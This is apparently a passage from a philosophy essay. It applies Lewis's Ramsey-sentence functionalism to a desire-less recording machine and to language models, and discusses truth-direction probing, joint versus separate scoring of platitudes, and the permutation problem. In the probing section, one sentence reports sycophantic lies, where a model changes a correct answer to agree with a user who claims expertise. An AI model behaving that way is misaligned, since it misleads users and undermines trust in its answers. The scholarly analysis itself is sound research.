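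The cluster also handles partial minds awkwardly. Lewis introduced it so that the definition would survive if common sense turned out to be wrong about a few things, not to admit unusual systems. Suppose the recorder has its gate motor and satisfies L1, L2, L4 and L5. None of these mentions desire, so any state at all can take the third place in the trio. The third state could be the warmth of the motor or the rust on the gate, alongside the camera reading and the record. By the rule in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, when more than one trio fits, none of the terms names anything. The machine then has no beliefs, even though belief would be the same state in every trio. Lewis's later suggestion that such terms are ambiguous gives a more sensible result, because for this machine "desire" is hopelessly ambiguous but "belief" need not be.

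### Satisfying a platitude by doing nothing

The recorder's score of 3 out of 6 depends on the convention that empty satisfaction earns no marks. Without that convention, the platitudes are plain conditionals, as in elementary logic. The recorder's score then rises to 6, because it satisfies L3 and L6 by having no desires, and L4 by never pursuing anything that it could fail to stop pursuing. The planner's score also rises to 6, since a system with no eyes and no perceptions cannot violate L1 or L2, and a stone would score 6 as well.

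Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*. Lewis's 1970 paper offers the beginning of a remedy by assuming that a theory is false if any of its new terms names nothing. He notes that this doesn't hold for some sentences, such as "There is no such substance as phlogiston", which is true precisely because "phlogiston" names nothing. But it is a fair assumption about a theory that introduces a term to name something. On this assumption, the six platitudes together imply that desire exists, so they are not all true of the recorder.

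The assumption needs some adjustment before it can serve as a scoring rule. Lewis lets theoretical terms name properties and states of any sort, so "desire" might name a state that nothing is ever in. We therefore have to require that the system, or a normal member of its kind, is sometimes in the named state. The assumption also concerns the theory as a whole, but we have to score each platitude separately. If we do, the recorder loses L3 and L6, which mention desire. It keeps L4, because the only mental state L4 mentions is belief, and "pursue" describes behaviour. To bring the score back to 3, we must also require that the situation in the platitude sometimes arises, which for L4 means that the creature sometimes pursues something.

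| Rule | Recorder | Planner | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous satisfaction counts | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Every mental term in the platitude must name a state that occurs | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The situation in the platitude must also sometimes arise | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| In addition, if one mental term names nothing, none of them does | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rules correct a quirk of logic that would give a stone a perfect score, a result nobody would defend. The fourth rule restates the incoherence argument as a scoring rule, and the reasons for adopting the third rule do not support it. Lewis's assumption does imply that the full theory is false of the recorder, but a theory's terms can still refer when the theory is false. In the detective's story, "X" still names Plum even if a single wrong time makes the story false.

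### What the records would do

Premise 3 would be false if a state's role depended on what it *would* do in combination with the right other states. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, illustrates this with Otto, who believes that all men are mortal but may never have heard of Socrates. Otto's belief has never led him to conclude that Socrates was mortal, but on a causal theory it can still be the same belief as everyone else's, because it would lead to that conclusion if he came to believe that Socrates was a man. Similarly, the recorder's record that the van is in the yard might be a belief because it would lead the recorder to go to the yard if the recorder came to want the van.

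However, what the record would do depends on how an engineer installed the desire. A railway timetable would also guide behaviour if someone built a robot to read it, and nobody thinks timetables have beliefs. The potential to guide behaviour has to be in the system already. A person who has lost interest in everything still has whatever connects her beliefs to her actions, and it would work again if her interest returned. The recorder has no such connection, so comparing it with Otto does little to show that it has beliefs.

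Stich himself thinks that potential is not enough for belief, and his main example is a real woman, Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, first of recent events, such as who had won a Senate race and where she had left her knitting. Later she forgot how the Senate differs from the House, what a president does, and who George Washington was. A few weeks before her death, she could still answer that McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

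Nearly everyone Stich asked thought that she clearly no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Yet if the disease only erased memories and left her reasoning intact, as he supposes, the surviving memory kept its full potential and would have combined with the lost memories just as before if she had recovered them.

Mrs. T lost beliefs, not desires, so her case bears most directly on holism about the contents of beliefs. It does not count against the recorder having beliefs, because the recorder passes L5, which she fails. She could not infer "dead" from "assassinated", but the recorder can infer that a van in the yard is inside the fence.

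Mrs. T's decline was gradual, so it would be arbitrary to say that she stopped believing in McKinley's assassination when she forgot one particular fact. Stich finds that people have a "yes and no" reaction to intermediate cases. Suppose future scientists with a very different theory of hydrogen say that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was full of hydrogen. Most people feel that this is sort of the same belief as ours and sort of not. Such reactions suggest that a state can be more or less of a belief, but not that every belief-like feature earns a fixed amount of credit. By the end, Mrs. T's remark about McKinley still had some of these features, yet people gave it no credit at all. Stich also warns that judgments about what someone believes shift with the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence for any exact rule.

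Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief allows for these in-between cases. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, a being is a borderline case if it has some but not all of the dispositions typical of a believer, which include dispositions to act, to draw conclusions and to have conscious experiences. On this view, the recorder is at best a borderline believer. This is a kind of partial credit, but it leaves open whether the recorder is a believer at all, and it does not divide belief into portions and credit the recorder with three of them.

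### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) challenges premise 2, that the belief role includes producing action. Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that stand rooted to the ground and take a keen interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, but they cannot behave in any way and have no dispositions to behave. If such creatures are possible, neither belief nor desire needs any connection with action.

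The Weather Watchers have desires, perhaps for a little sun, but do not act on them, so defenders of the recorder cannot simply cite them as believers without desires. According to Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, the story is mainly an attack on the idea, common among analytic functionalists, that wanting is a disposition to act. It supports the case for the recorder only indirectly. If the Weather Watchers have beliefs, then belief does not need L3, which is the critic's main reason for thinking that belief needs desire.

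Lewis could credit a paralysed person with beliefs and desires because the same states cause other people to move. He can't say this about the Weather Watchers, since none of them ever moves. One could reply that they *would* act if they had limbs. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects that if we are this liberal about which circumstances count, it will always make sense to say that anyone with a desire is disposed to act. The supposed connection between desire and action then rules nothing out.

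Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans*, replies to a similar case, about people who feel pain but never show it. He accepts a dispositional theory of belief and other attitudes, though not of pain, and he thinks the case is no threat to that theory. Such people still have inner dispositions, for example to talk silently to themselves and to draw conclusions, and if they show nothing outwardly, it is because some opposing force prevents it. Only the first half of this reply applies to the Weather Watchers, who have the inner dispositions but no behaviour for a force to hold back.

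Of the six platitudes, L1, L2, L5 and L6 would be true of the Weather Watchers. L6 applies because a Weather Watcher who wants sun and believes an east wind will bring it will tend to want an east wind. But L6 alone does not distinguish desire from dread, since someone who dreads a flood and believes heavy rain will bring one tends to dread heavy rain. Without L3, then, nothing on the list separates a Weather Watcher who wants rain from one who dreads it. Strawson would say the difference lies in feeling, because he thinks wanting is more closely related to pleasure and displeasure than to action. Roughley agrees that a disposition to act is not the core of wanting, but finds little argument for Strawson's positive claim about feeling. An analytic functionalist could accept that claim by adding a platitude about pleasure to the list.

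The Weather Watchers would be more like the recorder if they had no desires. Suppose they see clouds building in the west and work out that rain will arrive by evening, and do not care whether it does. It is easy to imagine that they still believe rain is coming, but this may be because we imagined them as conscious thinkers from the start. L1 to L6 do not mention consciousness, and nothing in the description of the recorder suggests that it is conscious, so the same judgment may not extend to the recorder.

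### A smaller theory

Someone who wants to give the recorder credit can also change the theory by dropping L3, L4 and L6, since the recorder satisfies everything that remains. Lewis seems to allow this when he suggests replacing a theory T that nothing quite realizes with a weaker theory T′.

According to Lewis, if T′ replaces T as the theory that introduces the terms, the rest of T becomes a set of further hypotheses about the things T′ names. So if L1, L2 and L5 define belief, then L3 (that people act on their beliefs to get what they want) is no longer part of what "belief" means. It becomes a discovery, much like the discovery that people think with their brains. But someone who denied that people ever act this way would seem to have misunderstood the word "belief", whereas someone who agreed with Aristotle that the brain cools the blood would not.

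Lewis also asked for a *slight* weakening, but the smaller theory drops half the platitudes and one of the three unknowns. It is as if the detective retold the story without Z, the billiard room or the lead pipe. Plum might still fit what remained of X's part, but so might other people. Lewis himself points out that a stronger theory runs less risk of having several realizations, and the smaller theory, being weaker, runs more. For example, "having the information that" fits L2 and L5 about as well as "believing" does. A creature that perceives a van has the information that there is a van, and a creature that has some information tends to have its simple consequences as well.

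For these reasons it seems better to give the state that the smaller theory defines its own name, such as *registering*. The recorder registers things in the full sense, with 3 marks out of 3. This is a real difference between the recorder and a stone, and the incoherence argument gives us no reason to deny it. But the three marks are then for registering, and we would need a further argument to count them as half of what it takes to have beliefs and desires.

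### Language models

Much of the recent debate about language models concerns systems that seem to have one role without the other. Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether such a model has a mind into whether it has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first. One of their examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model also played equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

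Like the recorder, the Othello model keeps track of a small world, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that it has beliefs. They think a system could meet the main conditions for representing the world and still behave in too disorganised a way to have beliefs or desires. They leave open whether current models have the right dispositions to act. As evidence that they do, they cite coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. As evidence against, they mention that a user sets the agent's goals, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that training and instructions may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of one set of desires. They take most seriously the worry that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour.

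Some of these doubts are more serious for L3 than others. The origin of a desire doesn't matter to L3, since an employee who adopts her employer's goal can pursue it as intelligently as one of her own. Instability is a greater problem, because L3 requires a state that keeps a system aimed at one thing while its beliefs change. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. That would help if behaviour were stable within a session.

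The critic of the recorder argues that a system without desires has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, use the same connections to argue in the opposite direction. They observe that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that whatever reliably answers questions knows things and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals, so a system with one of these capacities will probably have the rest. They note that belief without desire is impossible according to functionalism, but their argument does not rely on that theory. They treat the connections as strong evidence, so a single mental state could still exist alone, though anyone is unlikely to meet one. In their example, Adam accepts that the chatbot Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They reply that we judge what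 students know by their answers, and that Adam needs a reason to treat Claude differently.

In people, answering, believing and wanting come together, but an engineer can build one without the others. Suppose the recorder had a loudspeaker and said "yes" when someone asked whether the van was inside the fence. If this counts as answering, then by Cappelen and Dever's reasoning it is strong evidence that the recorder has goals, which is hard to believe. If it doesn't count, they need to explain what real answering involves, and the critic will say that it involves wanting something. They would respond by looking at longer conversations, since they point out that people quickly see through an automated telephone menu, while ChatGPT has held up under far more exposure. That is a fair reply about ChatGPT, but it relies mostly on the first observation, that ChatGPT answers questions, and much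 less on the connections between answering, believing and wanting.

A model's statements about its own desires are weaker evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critique of arguments against mentality in language models, describes a common strategy for explaining such statements away. For example, some sceptics dismiss a model's reports of conscious experience on the grounds that the way the model came to produce them already explains them. The same strategy works fairly well against "I'd love to help", which a model could have picked up from people who write such things. It works less well against thousands of correct answers to new questions, since a model needs some way of tracking the facts to produce them. So the evidence for something like belief in these models may be better than the evidence for desire, even though the incoherence argument rules out belief without desire.

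*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) rejects the view that a machine either has a cognitive capacity at the human level or lacks it entirely. On that view, any large gap between human and machine performance would prove that the machine lacked the capacity, and people who fail a reasoning test would be unable to reason. This is a good reply to sceptics who cite examples of failure, but it does not answer the incoherence argument, which is about belief without desire. The recorder could draw every simple consequence of its records without a mistake and still want nothing.

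The language agents of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini avoid the argument by having both beliefs and desires. The program scores an agent's stored observations for importance and has the language model draw general conclusions from them. It then uses these, together with the agent's goals, to plan the day, and the agent can revise the plan as things happen. Premise 4 is false of such an agent if its stored goals are desires.

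If we deleted every goal from one agent's files but left its observations alone, the observations could still be beliefs on Lewis's approach, because in normal agents of that kind such observations combine with goals to produce action. But the company might also release a version with the same code and stored observations that never had any goals. If that version counted as a new kind, its observations would not be beliefs, even though they matched the first agent's word for word. Species give us a rough idea of what a kind is for animals, but for software the answer may depend on how a company divides up its products, and it would be odd if that settled whether something had beliefs.

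*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) reports an experiment that bears on what a belief would do if its owner acquired a goal. Smolin and Wilder gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case. Some asked how likely something was, such as a patient having the disease. Others asked for a decision, and many of these set the stakes by stating a probability threshold, how bad each kind of error would be, or the odds of a bet. A threshold of 33 per cent, for example, amounts to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

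From some of a model's responses to a case, they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, and used z to predict its other responses. For decisions with stated stakes, the formula was

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the stakes imply, α and β are constants estimated from the data, and logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). When β is positive, the further z is above τ, the more likely the model is to say yes. For the most capable models, these predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, even for domains and ways of stating the stakes that Smolin and Wilder had left out when they fitted the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

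In these tests, the same z combined with whatever goal the prompt supplied. The capable models therefore have a working connection between their information and new goals, which the recorder lacks. A critic could reply that a model that reliably adopts the stakes in a prompt already has a desire to do what the prompt asks. In that case, premise 4 is false of the model. If the model has no such desire, premise 3 is doubtful, because something in the model functions as a belief as soon as a goal is available.

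## The same states must fill the roles throughout

The recorder plainly lacks desires and the planner plainly lacks senses. It is harder to see what is wrong with a system that has some state to fit each platitude but no set of states that fits them all. Suppose an engineer puts the two machines in one cabinet. Cameras feed a log, which records what is in the yard and adds simple consequences. A separate task file, with no connection to the log, holds the facts and goals that people type in and steers a motorised trolley. This planner is cruder than the original because it never draws conclusions from the typed facts.

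The machine satisfies each of the six platitudes taken separately. The cameras register what is in front of them (L1), and the log records what they register (L2) and adds the simple consequences (L5). The trolley does whatever the file lists as a way of reaching a stored goal (L3) and stops when the file lists the goal as met (L4). The machine also adds a new goal when the file lists it as a means to an existing one (L6). But nothing in the cabinet fills the whole role of belief. If a van blocks the gate, the log contains that fact while the file still lists the gate as clear, so the trolley drives into the van.

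The inspector has shown that for each platitude, some states fit it. The Ramsey sentence requires that some states fit all the platitudes. Let a *joint assignment* be a choice of one state for each mental term, kept fixed while every platitude is checked, and write a for any such choice. In symbols, the inspector has shown

∀i ∃a (a fits Lᵢ),

whereas the Ramsey sentence requires

∃a ∀i (a fits Lᵢ).

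Inferring the second formula from the first is a scope error. A shop with two part-time clerks can have a clerk at the counter at every hour even though neither clerk is there at every hour. Lewis's method avoids the error by replacing each mental term with the same variable wherever the term occurs. Similarly, in his detective story, a listener who takes X to be Plum in Uganda and Green in the billiard room has not found out who X is.

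### Separate and joint scores

A scoring rule that checks each platitude on its own builds the error into the arithmetic. Let fᵢ(a) be a mark from 0 to 1 for how well Lᵢ holds under assignment a, and let the weights w₁ to wₙ be non-negative and add up to 1. Someone who checks separately takes the best assignment for each platitude and then averages:

separate score = w₁ maxₐ f₁(a) + ... + wₙ maxₐ fₙ(a).

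Someone who checks jointly fixes one assignment, averages its marks over the whole list, and reports the result for the best assignment:

joint score = maxₐ [w₁f₁(a) + ... + wₙfₙ(a)].

The joint score can never be higher than the separate score. Let a* be the assignment with the best average. Its mark on any platitude is at most the highest mark that any assignment gets on that platitude, since a* is itself one of the assignments:

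fᵢ(a*) ≤ maxₐ fᵢ(a).

Multiplying both sides by wᵢ and summing over the list gives the joint score on the left and the separate score on the right. The two are equal only if a single assignment does at least as well as every other on each platitude with nonzero weight.

In the cabinet, the camera readings are the only candidate for perception and the stored goals are the only candidate for desire. The assignments therefore differ only in whether the log (s₁) or the file (s₂) counts as belief.

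| | s₁, the log, as belief | s₂, the file, as belief | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 6 |

With equal weights, the separate score is 6 out of 6 and the joint score is 4 out of 6. The one repair that would stop the trolley from hitting the van is a cable that keeps the log and the file identical. Adding it would raise the joint score to 6 but leave the separate score unchanged.

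Adding a third candidate, status s₃, which a fact has if it is in the log or in the file, would not rescue the perfect score, because a fact that is only in the log still has no effect on the trolley. We could instead define s₃ as the log for L2 and L5, and as the file for L3, L4 and L6. This candidate fits every platitude, but only because its definition switches between stores to suit each one. Joint scoring is worthless if such candidates count, so we need Båve's requirement that the states be reasonably natural. A natural state doesn't have to be in one place. A pattern spread over thousands of units could qualify, provided that it works as a whole.

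### Looking for one belief state in a language model

Researchers who look for beliefs inside language models face the same choice between separate and joint checking. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside because a model's behaviour is limited evidence, whereas researchers can read and alter every one of its internal activations. They want to find a representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. They give four conditions for such a representation to count as belief-like, and each is a matter of degree:

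- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true, on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to logical combinations of sentences, and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
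- Use: the model tends to rely on the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, to produce its output.

Accuracy corresponds roughly to L1 and L2 together, coherence to L5, and use to L3. Uniformity resembles the rule that the assignment must stay fixed, applied across topics, and has no corresponding platitude. Herrmann and Levinstein interpret "the same method" strictly, so they would count a model as using two methods if it stored truth along one direction in its activations but reversed that direction for some topics. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and allow that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of them.

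A representation can meet any one of these conditions without being a belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein had found in earlier work that the probes were not detecting truth, since their accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negated sentences. Use alone is also insufficient. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four conditions to representations of emotion in language models and finds the strongest evidence for use, partial support for coherence, and no adequate evidence yet for uniformity. Accuracy does not apply, since there is no fact for an emotion to get right. A representation can therefore affect a model's output without being anything like a belief. The conditions have to be met together, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) likewise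 treats them as connected standards that require studying representation, use and behaviour jointly.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether the same states fill the roles throughout. Ying and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. A linear probe looks for a direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the others. They failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, scoring about 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. But a probe trained on all the material at once did well everywhere, so the model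 has a general truth direction.

When they then pushed the model's activations along a direction specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing the activations along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may play no part in causing the model to answer truthfully.

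Of the four conditions, the general direction does well on accuracy and uniformity but poorly on use, while the specific directions do well on use but fail uniformity. Someone who checked these three conditions separately could find them all met, even though no single direction meets all three. The specific directions are also distinct from the general one. After the researchers removed four general directions from the activations, specific directions still sorted the statements in their own subject and did little better than chance elsewhere. As with the log and the file, different states fill different roles, though the evidence about use is limited because changing activations is a crude test of what a model normally uses.

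Other findings make it less clear what should count as one state. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers of a model for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks, and that instructions in the prompt can change them. Herrmann and Levinstein would still accept the procedure as uniform if a theory specified in advance which layer to read for which kind of sentence. But researchers who try every layer on every task and report the best result each time have gone back to separate scoring.

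A belief state may also involve more than one direction. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models on true statements, false statements, and statements about things that do not exist, such as the claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate. They found that the models do not encode truth and falsehood as mirror images, and that a distinct signal marks statements that are neither. A probe with a single axis has to place the Staakess claim at one end or somewhere between true and false. A joint assignment can use three signals together to fill the belief role, as long as it uses the same three throughout.

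Smolin and Wilder obtained another kind of joint fit, in which their number z had to stay the same across all 16 prompts for a case. A single real number can encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it are flexible enough, so they restricted the rules. For example, a higher z could never make a "yes" less likely when "yes" suits the case in which the event happens. They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, but the predictions did not detectably improve. For the most capable models, then, something close to a single degree of belief fits the behaviour. But z summarises outputs, and several internal states could together produce the same pattern.

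None of these studies shows that one internal state meets all four conditions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also find no consensus in their review of earlier work. In their account, Marks and Tegmark's experiments support accuracy and uniformity, while Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence on use is unclear. Bürger and colleagues found one truth direction that generalises to new topics and another that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede remark that a truth direction that went mostly unused would be very unlike anything in our mental lives.

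Friedman and Duede's main criticism would stand even if one state met all four conditions. As well as believing things, people *accept* them, which in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense means treating them as settled for the purposes of action. A lawyer may assume that her client is telling the truth while privately doubting it. Her assumption guides what she does, bears on many subjects, and has to fit with her other assumptions. An internal state of a model could therefore meet the conditions and still be only an acceptance. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptances shift with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can detect this difference, and conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour in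 many settings.

In an example from neuroscience, researchers studied weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. Others later watched the fish catch prey and found that whole-body signals mostly indicate communication, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When researchers then applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

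The criticism is good, but it supports adding conditions more than it counts against examining internal states. A fifth condition could require that the representation not change merely because the stakes do. Smolin and Wilder already did something like this for behaviour when they varied the stakes and kept the same z. An acceptance that changed with the stakes would have made the fit poor. Admittedly, the stakes existed only as statements in a prompt. The obvious next step is to find an internal state that tracks z and test whether it also stays the same when the stakes change.

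### Different parts of one system

So far the question has been whether one state fills a role throughout. People can make the same mistake about whole systems. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, imagines a product made of several programs, including a planning loop, a shared scratchpad, a memory database and a confidence estimator. Each satisfies a different item on a list of indicators of consciousness. Users see a single name and a single "I", and it is tempting to infer that one thing satisfies the whole list. Khadangi calls this inference the "Mereological Quantifier Shift", where "mereological" means concerning parts and wholes:

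∀i ∃x Iᵢ(x), therefore ∃x ∀i Iᵢ(x).

Here Iᵢ(x) means that x satisfies indicator i. Khadangi is right that the inference is invalid, but its conclusion may still be true. One part of a car burns fuel and another grips the road, and the car does both. A defender of the product can likewise say that the whole product plans, remembers and estimates.

Lewis's method allows different components to fill different roles. Perception can be in the cameras and belief in the log, provided they act on each other as the platitudes describe. If one company sells a camera in Oslo and a log in Lima under one name, they still don't satisfy L2 unless what the camera registers gets into the log. L2, L3 and L6 each mention two mental roles, so applying the list includes checking whether the components are connected. A list whose indicators each mention a single feature needs a separate test for this.

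The choice of boundary matters too. Khadangi points out that if we draw the boundary of a system widely enough, it will contain almost any features we like, and that if we draw it narrowly the features will belong to separate things. We should therefore name the system S first and let the assignments range only over its own states:

joint score of S = max over assignments a within S of [w₁f₁(a) + ... + wₙfₙ(a)].

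We can compare the scores of several candidate systems, and the comparison may give us a reason to redraw the boundary, which Khadangi allows. But we can't use one system for L2 and another for L3. Khadangi also proposes drawing the boundary around a continuing physical process that inherits the consequences of its own earlier discriminations. That proposal is part of a theory of consciousness, and L1 to L6 don't require it.

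For language models, the possible believers include the trained model and each separate run of it. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, then split the run into branches and measured the degree of belief in each branch independently. They found that beliefs change noticeably during the reasoning, so a belief is sometimes better credited to a particular run than to the model. An inspector who took L2 from one run and L3 from another could be combining the states of two different believers.

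### When several assignments fit equally well

The cabinet has no assignment that fits the whole list. A list of platitudes can also have the opposite problem, where too many assignments fit it. This tends to happen when the platitudes connect the new terms mainly to one another.

Michael Smith described this difficulty, which he called the permutation problem, in *The Moral Problem*. Eriksson and Francén (2024) note in *Platitudes and opacity* that the book analyses moral judgements through platitudes about morality. Smith illustrated the problem with colour words. Two platitudes about red are that red things look red to normal people in normal light, and that red is more like orange than like green. But if we replace every colour word with a variable, we can say only that red is a property that makes things look a certain way and resembles some such properties more than others, which is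 equally true of yellow. The platitudes seemed so informative about red only because we already knew what the other colour words meant.

Lewis (1997) gives a version of the problem in *Naming the Colours*, using two definitions. Red is the surface property that typically causes experience of red, and experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause. To remove the circle, we can define the two together, as the pair of a property and a state such that the property typically causes the state. But green and the experience of green also fit this definition, as does every other colour with its experience. Adding more colours to the theory makes the problem worse, because we can then shuffle the names among them.

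Platitudes about resemblance narrow down which hue each colour name refers to, but they don't settle it. Suppose for simplicity that six hues lie at equal distances around a circle, in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple. There are 720 ways of pairing the six names with the six hues. If each name must have the right neighbours, 12 ways remain, because we can start at any of the six places and go round in either direction. Adding the platitude that blood is red reduces the 12 to two. The platitude that leaves are green rules out neither of these, since green is opposite red and stays where it is when we reverse the direction. Adding the platitude that the sky is blue leaves only one pairing.

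Lewis likewise thinks that resemblances can identify further colours only after something else has identified a few. He considers examples such as blood, well-watered leaves, the sky and flames. The examples must be common knowledge to be platitudes, which excludes many that philosophers like to use, such as pillar boxes, which are red in England but green in Ballybunnion. But Lewis does not think everyone has to share the same examples. Followers of two kinds of football could each learn "red" from their own teams' jumpers and know nothing about the other sport. They could still talk to each other about red things, as long as everyone knew that the two definitions picked out the same colour.

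Mental terms have the same problem if we take away the platitudes that mention surroundings or behaviour. Of the six, that leaves L2, L5 and L6. Perceiving fits the variable x in L2, since people tend to believe what they perceive, but so does remembering. Desire fits the variable z in L6, but so does dread, as in the case of the Weather Watchers. Even with belief held fixed, there are now four assignments:

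- x is perceiving and z is desire;
- x is perceiving and z is dread;
- x is remembering and z is desire;
- x is remembering and z is dread.

Restoring L1 rules out remembering, because people do not usually remember something when it is before their eyes. Restoring L3 rules out dread, because people do not tend to do what they believe will bring about the thing they dread. Links to stimuli and behaviour therefore distinguish candidates that links among mental states cannot. Having just any such link on the list is not enough. L1 does not separate desire from dread, just as the fact that leaves are green does not settle which way round the colours go.

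*Ramsey equivalence* (2017), a paper on Ramsey sentences in the philosophy of science, argues that if we replace every predicate in a theory with a variable and let the variables range over any classes of things, the only information left is at most how many things there are. The paper contrasts this with a miniature theory of colour in which nothing is both red and blue, all and only red things consist of "scarlatineal" particles, and all and only blue things consist of "azurean" ones. Anyone who knows which things are red and which are blue can work out where the particles are, so there is only one way to assign the new terms. Few real theories connect their terms to observation so tightly. Folk psychology does not, though Lewis keeps causal words among the O-terms, which excludes many of the arbitrary classes that cause the problem.

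The same reasoning explains why coherence is a weak test of belief in a language model. Coherence relates the model's sentences only to one another. Ten logically independent claims can be marked true or false in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and each extends to a coherent set of answers about all their logical combinations. As Herrmann and Levinstein say, truth in some other possible world is as coherent as truth in ours. The accuracy condition links the sentences to the world, and the use condition links them to the model's behaviour. Even these conditions don't always single out truth, since a property such as being true and widely believed may coincide with truth on every sentence in the test. The use condition is also hard to apply because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals, so different combinations of belief and goal can predict the same output.

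When ties remain, there is no unique nearest realization, and by Lewis's original rule the terms name nothing. Uniqueness applies to the whole assignment, and in a note to the 1972 paper Lewis warns against checking it one variable at a time. Suppose Plum gave a lead pipe to one person and Green gave lead pipes to two. Then only Plum gave a pipe to exactly one person, but three pairs of people fit "x gave a pipe to y", so the description does not single out a pair.

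By 1997 Lewis had a more relaxed rule for ties. If the tied assignments are very different, the terms name nothing. If they are very similar, it is indeterminate which of them the terms name, but this usually does no harm. In between, it is indeterminate which verdict is right. For example, if the cabinet had a spare copy of its task file that the machine always updated and consulted along with the original, we would not need to decide which copy contained its beliefs.

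The case of the log and the file is different. On the full list, the file satisfies four of the six platitudes and the log satisfies three, so the file is the nearest thing to belief in the cabinet, if four out of six is near enough. Without L4, each satisfies three out of five. The two are so different that, if they tie, "belief" names nothing in the machine on either version of Lewis's rule. Whether "belief" names the file therefore depends on a single platitude, L4, which may largely repeat L3. If it does, the file leads only because of the repetition.

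## Why belief and desire must be measured together

Even when it is clear which state fills the belief role and which fills the desire role, an observer may not know what the creature believes or how strongly it wants things. Often the only evidence is behaviour, which depends on belief and desire together. An observer can therefore be wrong about both and still predict everything the creature does, if the two errors exactly cancel out.

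Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella to work. She may think the probability of rain is 0.2, and that getting caught in it without an umbrella would cause her 10 units of annoyance, while carrying one causes 1 unit whatever the weather. Her expected annoyance is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if she leaves it at home and 1 if she takes it, so she takes it. She might instead think the probability of rain is 0.5, mind getting wet less, and mind carrying an umbrella more on dry days because she feels foolish.

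| | If she puts rain at 0.2 | If she puts rain at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of going without, in rain | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of going without, when dry | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of carrying, in rain | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cost of carrying, when dry | 1 | 1.6 |
| Expected loss from going without | 2 | 2 |
| Expected loss from carrying | 1 | 1 |

To get the right-hand column, multiply each cost by the old probability of that weather divided by the new one. The multiplier is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for rain and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dry weather. The same method works for any number of states and actions. Let P(s) be the probability of state s and u(a, s) the utility of action a in that state. Choose any other probabilities P′ that give no state a probability of zero, and set

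u′(a, s) = [P(s)/P′(s)] u(a, s).

Then for every action

Σ P′(s) u′(a, s) = Σ P(s) u(a, s),

because P′(s) cancels in each term. Economists call utilities like those in the right-hand column *state-dependent*, since the value of the same thing varies with the state of the world.

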